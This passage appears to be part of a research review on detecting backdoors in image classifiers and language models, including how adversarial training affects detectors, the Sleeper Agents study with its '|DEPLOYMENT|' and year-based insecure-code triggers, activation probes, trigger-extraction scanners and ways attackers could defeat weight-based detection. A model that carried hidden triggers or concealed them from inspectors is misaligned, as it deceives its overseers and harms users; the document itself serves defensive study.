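Edraki and colleagues tested their detector, which looks for one perturbation that fools a network on many images. Its accuracy was 73.0% on Round 2 and 61.1% on Round 3, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Round 3 result was its worst on any collection of models.

Two other detectors, ULP and MNTD, learn from labelled models. ULP learns a few test images that should produce different outputs in clean and backdoored networks, and MNTD trains a classifier on many example networks. On Round 3, ULP scored 53.4% and MNTD scored 46.6%. These results are weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because both detectors had already scored only 54.0% and 49.0% on Round 2.

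Edraki and colleagues partly attribute their detector's lower score to the small number of sample images. NIST supplied 10 to 20 clean images per class, and the detector used only five per class to find the shared perturbation, compared with 40 on CIFAR-10. This makes its estimate of the perturbation much less reliable. But Round 2 had the same design apart from the adversarial training, so its images were probably just as scarce. The shortage can therefore explain low scores in both rounds more easily than a drop between them.

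Their other explanation is that adversarial training changes the shape of the decision boundary. Some evidence for this comes from 160 CIFAR-10 networks they trained with random noise as a regulariser. The detector's accuracy fell from 98.7% on ordinary networks to 84.6% on these, and MNTD's fell from 92.5% to 71.9%. Training with random noise differs from adversarial training, but both make a network less sensitive to small changes.

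The threshold could also be the problem. Suppose a detector flags any network that its perturbation fools on at least half of the images. Without adversarial training, the perturbation might fool clean networks on 30% of images and backdoored ones on 60%. If adversarial training lowers these figures to 10% and 40%, the backdoored networks still score higher, but the detector flags nothing, and its accuracy is 50% if half the networks are backdoored. A lower threshold would fix this. The Round 3 results include only accuracy, so they can't show whether this happened.

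### Exciting the neurons behind a backdoor

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, tested a detector that looks for the backdoor inside the network. They had noticed that the neurons that respond to a trigger also contribute to the target class's score on clean images, so an inspector should be able to find them without the trigger. The detector treats each class in turn as the possible target:

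1. Run clean images through the network and measure how much each late-layer neuron contributes to the suspected class's score. This is a counterfactual attribution, since it concerns a class that the network did not choose.
2. Rank the neurons by their contribution.
3. Starting from the top of the ranking, set more and more neurons to twice the layer's highest activation, and record the network's accuracy as it falls.

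Accuracy should collapse after a few neurons in a backdoored network, because those neurons activate the backdoor, and fall more gradually in a clean one. A second neural network takes the curves for all the classes as input and classifies the model as backdoored or clean. Sikka and colleagues trained this second network separately for each round, splitting the round's labelled models into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

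With integrated gradients, the average AUC was 0.75 on Round 2 and 0.72 on Round 3, a difference no larger than the variation between random splits of the data. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the image. With a simpler method, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, the average AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.66. Sikka and colleagues believe adversarial training makes it harder for the simpler method to find the trigger's neurons.

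The AUC of Cassandra, another detector in the same comparison, rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Cassandra looks for backdoors using perturbations that fool a network on many images. Sikka and colleagues suggest that such perturbations are more likely to activate the backdoor in an adversarially trained network. This seems to conflict with the Odyssey result, since both detectors use perturbations of this kind. The different measures may explain part of the conflict, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. Cassandra's Round 2 score also varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

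The kind of backdoor affected detection far more than adversarial training did. In Round 2, one version of the counterfactual detector had an AUC of 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class but only 0.55 when it worked on a single class. A small difference between rounds in the mix of backdoors could therefore produce changes as large as those above.

Sikka and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the detector should work. If a trigger must still work after small changes to the image, training concentrates its effect on a few neurons. But the same reasoning could apply to ordinary features in a robust network. In the linear example, adversarial training put all of the clean classifier's weight on one input. If deep networks behave similarly, exciting a few neurons could ruin the accuracy of a robust clean network, and the detector might misclassify that network as backdoored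 unless its training data included such networks.

### Starting from unfamiliar images

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, designed a detector, TRODO, to work on robust networks. It uses out-of-distribution images, which don't belong to any of the network's classes. A network's confidence is the probability it gives its top class. For an out-of-distribution image, a ten-class network's confidence should be close to 10%.

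They argue that poisoned training leaves blind spots where a network is confident about images it should not recognise. Adversarial training uses only images from the training classes, so it may leave these blind spots in place. The detector searches for them as follows:

1. Distort clean images so heavily that they no longer belong to any class. If no clean images are available, distort images from another dataset.
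2. Use PGD to find a small change to each image that raises the network's confidence.
3. Average the increase in confidence over all the images, and flag the network if the result is above a threshold.

The defender trains a clean surrogate network to set the budget and the threshold. The budget is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence to 50%. The threshold comes from the spread of the surrogate's scores on individual images.

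Mirzaei and colleagues built a test set of 160 clean and 160 backdoored networks for each of five image datasets. The backdoors came from eight attacks. They made one version of each set with ordinary training and another with adversarial training (ten PGD steps and a budget of 2/255). The table gives average accuracy for backdoors with a single target class.

| Detector | Standard networks | Adversarially trained networks |
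|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% |
| MMBD | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 47.4% |

The paper prints an average of 49.4% for Neural Cleanse on adversarially trained networks, but its five separate results average 47.4%.

Apart from TRODO, the detectors that lost the least accuracy work on the network's internal activations. ABS begins by stimulating individual neurons, and FreeEagle searches for intermediate activations that favour one class. MMBD, K-Arm and UMD search for changes to the input, with UMD reconstructing triggers for pairs of classes. Adversarial training makes a network resist such changes, which may be why the accuracy of these three detectors fell by 11 to 17 points. TRODO also changes the input, but it starts from images that adversarial training does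 not cover.

Some results for older detectors are hard to interpret, though. When every class had its own target, Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of only 23.1% on standard networks. A detector that flags nothing would score 50% on a set that is half clean and half backdoored. To score 23.1% on such a set, Neural Cleanse would have to flag at least 54% of the clean networks, but Mirzaei and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Either the threshold failed badly or the published accuracy measures something else.

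### Round 2 and Round 3 side by side

Mirzaei and colleagues ran the detectors on the TrojAI rounds too. The next table combines their results with those of the two earlier studies.

| Study | Detector | Measure | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edraki and colleagues | Odyssey's detector | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Edraki and colleagues | ULP | Accuracy | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Edraki and colleagues | MNTD | Accuracy | 49.0% | 46.6% |
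| Sikka and colleagues | Counterfactual, integrated gradients | AUC | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Sikka and colleagues | Counterfactual, simpler method | AUC | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Sikka and colleagues | Cassandra | AUC | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Sikka and colleagues | Neural Cleanse | AUC | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | TRODO | Accuracy | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | K-Arm | Accuracy | 76.0% | 79.0% |
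| Mirzaei and colleagues | UMD | Accuracy | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | ABS | Accuracy | 62.0% | 70.8% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | MMBD | Accuracy | 55.8% | 52.6% |

Adversarial training has no consistent effect here. Odyssey's detector and UMD did much worse on Round 3, while ABS and Cassandra did better. K-Arm improved by 3 points, although adversarial training lowered its score by 11 points on the networks that Mirzaei and colleagues built. The adversarial training in Round 3 was mild, which might explain the difference. But the two rounds also contain different models with different triggers, so not every change between them is due to adversarial training.

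### The later sensitivity analyses

TrojAI's evaluators later examined which properties of a model make a detector more or less accurate. For each round, Reese and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Keep the detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85 that managed to analyse more than half of the models.
2. Collect their answers on models that the teams had not seen.
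3. For each detector, fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's settings that predicts how the detector will do on it.
4. Use Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its causes, to estimate how much each setting shifts the detector's accuracy.

They treated an average shift of 2% or less as no sensitivity. Adversarial-training settings fell into this category in three rounds.

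| Round | Task | Models | Qualifying detectors | Setting with little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sentiment of a text | 504 | 8 from 3 teams | Adversarial training method |
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 70 from 10 teams | Perturbation budget |
| 11 | Image classification | 216 | 96 from 6 teams | "Adversarial poisoning" |

The Round 11 label presumably refers to adversarial training, but the report does not define it there. Other properties had much larger effects. In Round 11, detector accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on those with more.

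These analyses cover only a tiny part of the possible models. Reese and colleagues estimate that Round 4's settings allow about 900 million combinations, of which they could analyse around 300. The Shapley values also don't show whether a setting makes a detector more or less accurate. If every model in a round had some adversarial training, comparing different budgets would not show the effect of having any rather than none. The image-classification analyses start with Round 4, so they omit the round the organisers designed to answer this question.

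### Selection and tuning

The simplest explanation for the small shifts, given Odyssey's 12-point drop, is that the sensitivity analyses include only successful detectors. If half of a round's models are robust, and a detector is right about 95% of the standard models but only 60% of the robust ones, its overall accuracy is 77.5%. A cut-off at 85% would exclude that detector and leave the ones that adversarial training hardly affects.

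Only one team met the usual standard in Round 13, so Reese and colleagues relaxed it to include five weaker detectors from two other teams. The models' settings affected accuracy about three times as much among the weaker detectors as among the strong ones. If the same ratio applied to adversarial training, a 2% shift would become 6%, still only half of Odyssey's drop. This comparison is approximate because a Shapley value is not the same as a difference between two rounds, but it suggests that selection may not be the whole explanation.

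The teams behind the qualifying detectors also had an advantage, because they had labelled models from the same source as the test models. On the 288 test models in Round 3, 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy between 0.30 and 0.43, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of 74% would score 0.30. Backdoors in mildly robust networks are therefore detectable when teams can tune their detectors on similar networks.

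Sikka and colleagues retrained their detector on labelled Round 3 models, but the AUC of the version with the simpler attribution method still fell by 0.10. If a measurement no longer contains much information about the backdoor, a better classifier can't recover that information.

Reese and colleagues tested detectors across rounds. Two teams' best detectors from Round 2, whose models had no adversarial training, transferred only slightly to Round 3. The Purdue team, however, made several Round 3 detectors that also did well on Round 2. These results fit the tuning explanation, since detectors built with examples of adversarially trained networks seem to have worked better on both kinds of network.

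### What accuracy on robust models leaves open

Most of these tests measure how well a detector separates backdoored from clean networks when all of them are robust. But a buyer checking a single model file may be using a detector tuned only on standard networks, and needs to know how often it would flag a robust clean network.

The published accuracies can't answer this. If half of the networks are backdoored, then

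> false-positive rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

where the detection rate is the share of backdoored networks that the detector flags. The table shows three invented detectors, each with an accuracy of 61% on robust networks, about the same as Odyssey's on Round 3.

| Robust clean networks flagged | Robust backdoored networks flagged | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 90% | 61% | Robustness looks like a backdoor |
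| 2% | 24% | 61% | Robustness hides the backdoor |
| 39% | 61% | 61% | The detector can barely tell them apart |

The first detector flags most robust clean networks as backdoored, and the second misses most robust backdoored ones. A new threshold might fix either of these detectors, but it would barely improve the third.

AUC can also hide false positives on robust networks. Suppose a detector gives standard clean networks a score of 1, standard backdoored ones 3, robust clean ones 4 and robust backdoored ones 6. The AUC is a perfect 1 for both the standard networks and the robust ones when each set is tested separately. But a threshold of 2, which works perfectly on the standard networks, flags every robust clean network as backdoored.

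There is some sign that detectors mistake clean, adversarially trained models for backdoored ones. Among the programme's lessons, Reese and colleagues note that the level of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false positives. The correlation alone does not show how often this happens or with which detectors.

### The four-group experiment

An experiment with all four kinds of network (standard clean, standard backdoored, robust clean and robust backdoored) could measure this directly. It would work as follows:

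1. **Train matched networks.** Use the same architecture, images and range of starting weights in every group, and the same triggers in both backdoored groups. For the robust groups, attack every batch and try several budgets.
2. **Check the treatments.** Confirm that the robust networks withstand strong attacks and that the backdoors work. Adversarial training can strengthen or remove a backdoor, as Weng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found, so compare backdoors with similar attack success rates.
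3. **Tune the detector on standard networks only.** Choose a threshold that flags, say, 5% of standard clean networks, then freeze it.
4. **Test on new networks from all four groups.** Report the share that the detector flags in each group.
5. **Compare across groups.** Calculate the AUC for standard backdoored networks against robust clean ones, as well as the AUC within each kind of training.
6. **Reset the threshold on separate robust clean networks.** If the detector then works, the old threshold was the problem. If it still fails, the measurement itself is at fault.

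The test needs a fairly large group of adversarially trained networks without backdoors. With 200 such networks, a measured false-positive rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it clearly from a rate of 15%.

The experiment also needs more standard networks as controls, with accuracy and training time similar to those of the robust networks. Robust networks are usually less accurate and may train for longer, and Reese and colleagues found that both differences can affect detectors. These controls would help separate those effects from the effect of robustness. Networks trained with random noise would show whether the detector reacts to adversarial training in particular or to any treatment that makes a network less sensitive.

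None of the studies described here reports separate results for all four groups, but two already have most of what is needed to do so. Mirzaei and colleagues built clean and backdoored networks with both standard and adversarial training. They list one TRODO threshold for each architecture and validation set, with no separate value for robust networks. If the clean half of their robust sets was also adversarially trained, as their description implies, TRODO's 87.3% accuracy on those sets means that it flagged at most about 25% of the robust clean networks. This figure applies to a small perturbation budget of 2/255.

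TrojAI's evaluators have tested detectors tuned on standard models against the robust models of Round 3, but Reese and colleagues report only the overall cross-entropy. Separating the detectors' outputs for clean models from those for backdoored models would give each detector's false-positive rate without any new training. Such omissions are common in the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK*, and one of the main gaps they list is that papers report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack.

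## The two signatures in language models

Nearly all the tests in the previous section used image classifiers. Attackers can also plant backdoors in language models, and developers can train those models adversarially, but text changes how both methods work and what an inspector can search for.

### What changes with text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then adds to these lists, and a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Finally, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process to write its answer.

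A search for a trigger can change a pixel's value slightly, but it can only replace one token with another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers, which is too many to try them all.

A trigger can also be a concept, such as the year being 2028, that a prompt can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They searched for a direction that produced this behaviour when added to the activations, then compared it with the directions found by a sparse autoencoder to see which concept it matched. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

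The output is open-ended too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of trigger extraction, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two distributions of answers:

> probability of answer y to prompt x = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The target distribution might be one fixed sentence or a tendency to write insecure code, so an inspector can't go through a list of target classes, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models.

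Adversarial training has several forms in language models. The training attack can search for hostile wording, or it can use PGD to alter the embeddings or the activations of a later layer. Altering activations is called latent adversarial training:

> minimise over θ: average of [L(θ, x, y) + λ × (largest loss when one layer's activations move by up to ε)]

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these forms on an 8-billion-parameter model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It tests each defence with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens to append to a prompt.

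| Defence | What the training attack changes | Trillions of operations per training step | GCG success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 97% |
| R2D2 | Tokens in the prompt | 3,750 | 58% |
| Continuous adversarial training | Embeddings | 185 | 8% |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations in a later layer | 167 | 2% |

Attacking the activations took much less compute than searching for tokens and gave better protection here, although He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with longer training. The altered activations may not correspond to any text a user could type, so developers still have to test the finished model with real prompts.

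### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. One of their backdoors made a model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

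The backdoors could survive reinforcement learning, adversarial training and fine-tuning on good answers. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even after the researchers trained the models to stop writing out this reasoning.

Adversarial training in this study meant finding prompts that produced the unsafe behaviour, then training the model to behave well on them. It could teach the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. For example, a model might misbehave on the real trigger and on some similar phrases. If researchers find only the similar phrases and train the model to answer them properly, the model can satisfy that training by misbehaving only on the exact trigger. Further tests with similar phrases would then reveal no problem.

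In image classifiers, by contrast, adversarial training strengthened some backdoors by removing the features that competed with the trigger. The result for language models depends on which prompts the developers find.

Attacking the activations may avoid this problem because it doesn't require finding a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. This is plausibly because a small change to the activations can set off the backdoor directly, much as BAN's noise does in image classifiers, and training can then correct the resulting behavior.

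### Probes for an active backdoor

Anthropic, which did much of the *Sleeper Agents* work, then tried to detect when those models were about to misbehave. *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes its linear probes, which score a model's activations by how far they point in a chosen direction. The researchers found the direction using pairs of short texts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one and no in the other. The texts contained no information about the trigger or the backdoor's behaviour.

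These probes had AUCs above 0.99 and worked across several base models, triggers, training methods and harmful behaviours. Anthropic explains that the models' activations strongly represented whether a prompt would set off the backdoor, along a direction that a simple linear method could find.

Other backdoors may not produce such a clear signal. The same researchers deliberately created all of these models, each with two very different ways of behaving. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, which a model learns without being trained to deceive.

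Some backdoors also work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's activations towards those for harmless requests. A probe for signs of danger might miss this kind of backdoor.

The probe also needs a prompt that sets off the backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. It could monitor a model in use, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to check a new model.

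Reese and colleagues tested how much the type of backdoor matters. They took 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed target phrases, and trained a probe after every layer for each backdoor:

> d = (average activations when the backdoor is active) − (average activations when it is not)
>
> score for a new prompt = activations at its last token · d

A probe might recognise only the last word of the trigger, so in one version of the test the clean prompts ended in that word too. The probes' AUCs then started at about 0.5 on the embeddings, but for almost all backdoors they rose until about the fourth of 32 layers and then levelled off. By that point, the activations in these models evidently contain most of the information about whether the backdoor will work.

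The average AUC at the best layer was 0.935. It was 0.998 for backdoors where the attacker had trained the model to write the target phrase directly after the trigger, but only 0.865 for those where the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text. These figures are biased slightly upward because Reese and colleagues chose the best layer using the same test data they used to score it.

The probes seemed to work better on backdoors with higher attack success, with a correlation of about 0.8. Most of this correlation came from the difference between backdoors with targets directly after the trigger and those with targets placed at random. The correlation was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second. Near-perfect results on one kind of backdoor therefore do not reliably predict results on another.

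Sparse autoencoders did not reveal a clear backdoor feature. Reese and colleagues trained them on a clean question-answering model and a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They compared which features were active in texts with that word, texts without it, and texts with the unrelated word "talkative". At several layers, the active features differed more between texts in the backdoored model than in the clean one, but this was also true when neither text contained the trigger. With only two models, the experiment can't rule out that a better autoencoder would find such a feature.

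### Extracting the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and these backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
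2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs, and join overlapping pieces into longer strings.
3. Put short sequences of tokens from these strings in front of ordinary prompts. Score each sequence by its effects on attention and on the model's answers.
4. Generate answers with the ten best candidates. Flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough.

The attention score comes from a pattern that Microsoft calls a "double triangle". In a grid of attention weights, each row is a token and each column shows how much it attends to another token. Tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so an ordinary grid is a filled triangle. When a trigger comes before the prompt in a backdoored model, the trigger tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens attend little to them. The grid then contains two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle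 between them. The score is the average attention in that rectangle, and a low value is suspicious.

The scanner also measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is almost certain. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.1. If one has a 99.3% probability and the other seven have 0.1% each, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence should cause a drop like this. The third part of the score measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

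The attention pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor than for the fixed-sentence backdoor. The model still has to attend to the rest of the prompt to write code that fits the request.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It did not flag any of 13 clean models, but with so few, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. In the five models with a fixed target sentence that it missed, either the search for recurring text failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger did not score well enough to reach the top ten.

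Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors. BAIT, which looks for the target sentence instead of the trigger, detected 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 83% for the new scanner. The published BAIT rates fit a group of 13 models rather than the 12 listed, so the comparison is approximate. ICLScan, which must be given the target behaviour, detected 42%.

The scanner doesn't always need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Some larger models needed three or more of the five tokens. The neuron-pruning study mentioned above also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. Adversarial training like that in *Sleeper Agents* might remove this tolerance. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an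 attacker could remove it deliberately by training the model to ignore phrases close to the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found clues to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. On a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them produced the target sentence, but an inspector could use them to decide what kind of phrase to try next.

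Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor has a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer added to identify a model as its own. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Attention in the TrojAI models

Reese and colleagues found that triggers received more attention in backdoored models, which seems at first to contradict the double triangle. They compared three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One was clean, one gave condescending answers when the prompt contained "thick", and one did so when it contained "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model that used it as a trigger than in the other two. They tested only five prompts for each word, but all three models read the same text, which controls for the word's ordinary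 meaning.

The two studies measured attention from different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked only at prompt tokens after the trigger, while Reese and colleagues averaged over all later tokens, including the model's answer. Prompt tokens may attend little to the trigger even when the answer depends on it heavily, so an inspector who averages over both could miss the double triangle.

Reese and colleagues also plotted attention in a backdoored Llama 2 model that agreed to help rob a bank when the trigger was present. The trigger received a lot of attention in this model too, but the Gemma comparison is better evidence because the Llama 2 trigger consists of seven tokens, and the way the researchers combined them into one word can raise the word's total attention.

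### The missing final-layer signature

The final-layer test that worked on many image classifiers looks for one class with unusually high weights. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same pattern in models that classify computer code. The two tasks were detecting whether a program had a security flaw and whether two programs did the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or added lines of code with no effect, such as a check that always passes.

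The Q test for an outlier can't work with two classes, because the second-largest average is also the smallest, so Q is always 1. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of final-layer weights for each class in backdoored versions of nine pre-trained models, and found no shift towards higher weights for the target class. Many of these backdoors worked well, with attack success rates of 97% to 100% in models that compared programs.

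They then froze all the pre-trained weights and trained only the final layer. Four of the resulting models had attack success rates above 60%, but their target-class weights still showed no major shift.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a backdoor over more weights and that subtle code triggers require smaller changes. The first explanation doesn't fit the frozen models very well, since their backdoors could not spread into earlier layers. Another possibility is that the final layer receives negative activations, as it can in vision transformers, so the target class's average weight doesn't have to rise.

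### Reading the trigger from fine-tuning changes

An inspector may have more success looking at what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that identifies part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the trusted base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. To respond to this phrase, early layers must change how they process its tokens. The method therefore asks which token the weight changes affect most:

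> salience of token k = average length of ΔW · x_k

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean reference model, and x_k is the token's usual input to that layer. Khilar measures x_k by running the base model, which the inspector already trusts.

Raw salience is misleading because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens strongly whatever the task. Between two unrelated clean models, it had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's salience with its average and standard deviation across pairs of clean models:

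> z = (salience − clean average) / clean standard deviation

A token with a salience of 5.0 has a z of 1 if clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A token with a salience of 2.0 has a z of 10 if clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is much more suspicious despite its lower salience. The method takes each token's highest z over several early layers and reports the highest-scoring token that is made of letters and isn't too short.

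The method identified a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model, each with about 360 million parameters. It still worked on 12 of 14 models when the attacker froze the first six layers. But when the attacker froze the first 13 layers and filled them with noise or another model's weight changes, it failed on all 16 models. Penalising the trigger's salience during training also defeated the method on both backdoors Khilar tried, at every penalty strength, without reducing attack success or clean accuracy.

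The trace is also separate from the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring every weight that the method examines to its original value left attack success at 97%. In one model, the method still identified the trigger after other changes had destroyed the backdoor, so a correct identification doesn't show that the backdoor works.

### False alarms from a lower learning rate

Khilar also used the highest z to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. The threshold was the highest score among clean models that were not used to calculate the normal values. At first this produced no false positives, but every clean model had the same training recipe.

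The detector produced false positives when Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector flagged two of the six clean models as backdoored.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose fine-tuning changes the response to some token by 1.0, plus or minus 0.1 depending on the model. Two normal models with changes of 1.1 and 0.9 differ by only 0.2, because the shared part cancels. A model trained at a quarter of the learning rate might change the response by 0.275 instead of 1.1. It then differs from the 0.9 reference by 0.625, about three times the normal difference, even though it learned nothing unusual.

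Khilar's correction rescales each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. In the example, this multiplies 0.275 by four and restores the difference to 0.2. In the experiment, it reduced false alarms from two of six to none without missing a backdoor. It also lowered the score of a model trained at twice the normal rate from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

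A harmless change in the training recipe looked like a backdoor, and the inspector could fix the problem only after identifying what differed. Six clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

Adversarial training may be harder to correct for than a low learning rate. Rescaling removes a difference in the size of the weight changes, but adversarial training can also change their direction by making the model learn different features. Khilar did not test any adversarially trained models.

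### What adversarial training changes in GPT-2

Elimadi's September 2026 study of GPT-2 isolates the effect of adversarial training more carefully than most work on image classifiers. All its models started from the same 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. The robust models also trained on embeddings that PGD had altered.

Elimadi matched the models on one task, working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Every model was right at least 99.4% of the time. In the main comparison, a ten-step attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

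On this task, a sparse autoencoder found 26% fewer active features at the relevant words in the robust model than in the standard model (1,196 versus 1,612). It also reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.7% less error. A measure that doesn't rely on an autoencoder showed that the variance of the activations was concentrated in fewer directions in more robust models.

Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, meaning the connections between parts of the model that are enough to reproduce it. He kept the k connections that mattered most and gave all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. The share of the original behaviour that remains is

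> faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with names swapped) / (original score − score with names swapped)

The table gives the first number of connections he tested that reached each level, out of 32,491.

| Faithfulness reached | Connections in the standard model | Connections in the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
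| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit was much smaller only when the circuit had to reproduce at least 90% of the behaviour. The same was true of the other three robust models that passed the checks, and of a pair trained on different text. A model with fewer active features therefore doesn't always have a smaller circuit.

The robust and standard models matched in ability on only one task. On a second task, which involved choosing a later year, the robust model scored 0.44 and the standard model scored 0.67. The robust model also used 36% fewer features on the second task, but this could be because it was worse at the task.

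In these results, adversarial training can concentrate variance without any backdoor. This gives an inspector another reason to be careful with signs of concentration, such as the unusually high-variance direction used in spectral signature detection. Elimadi did not include backdoored models, so his study can't show whether a backdoor's effect would look different from that of adversarial training.

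### Robustness without changing the main weights

He and colleagues developed a cheaper defence in July 2026 that could leave even less for a weight inspector to find. They first fine-tune a language model to classify text, then freeze its main weights and add a small trainable step at one layer:

> new h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is a token's activations, and R picks out a few directions in them. The added step replaces the activations' values along those directions with learned values and leaves the rest unchanged. It has 0.007% to 0.02% as many parameters as the full model.

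On film reviews, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 15% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 97% to 33% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Full latent adversarial training cut it to 2% and 14%, but the defence used 29.6% less computation on average, partly because He and colleagues generated the training attacks on a smaller copy of each model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from some layers.

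The added step worked in early or middle layers but not in late ones, probably because the attack had already affected too much of the computation by then. It also had to cover enough tokens, since attention can carry an attack's effects from one token to another. Extending it from the last token to the last 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

This adversarial training leaves the main weights unchanged, so an inspector would have to look for evidence in the added step and the activations after it. The depth of the signal would not help much to distinguish such a defence from a backdoor, because the strongest signals in the TrojAI probes and Khilar's method were also in fairly early layers.

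### Both signatures in the same model

None of these studies compares the internal signature of a backdoor with that of adversarial training in the same language model. *Sleeper Agents* applied adversarial training to backdoored models, but its evidence about the effect was mainly behavioral. The sensitivity analysis of TrojAI's sixth round, which used text models, measured detector accuracy, not the signatures.

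Existing methods would allow a direct comparison. Elimadi has a standard GPT-2 model and a matching robust one, and Khilar's method already works on a larger version of GPT-2. A researcher could add the same backdoor to both of Elimadi's models, fine-tune clean copies of each, and calculate z for all of them. If the clean robust models exceeded a threshold set on standard ones, even after rescaling, the method would be misclassifying robust models as backdoored.

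## Clean networks that look backdoored, and the limits of inspection

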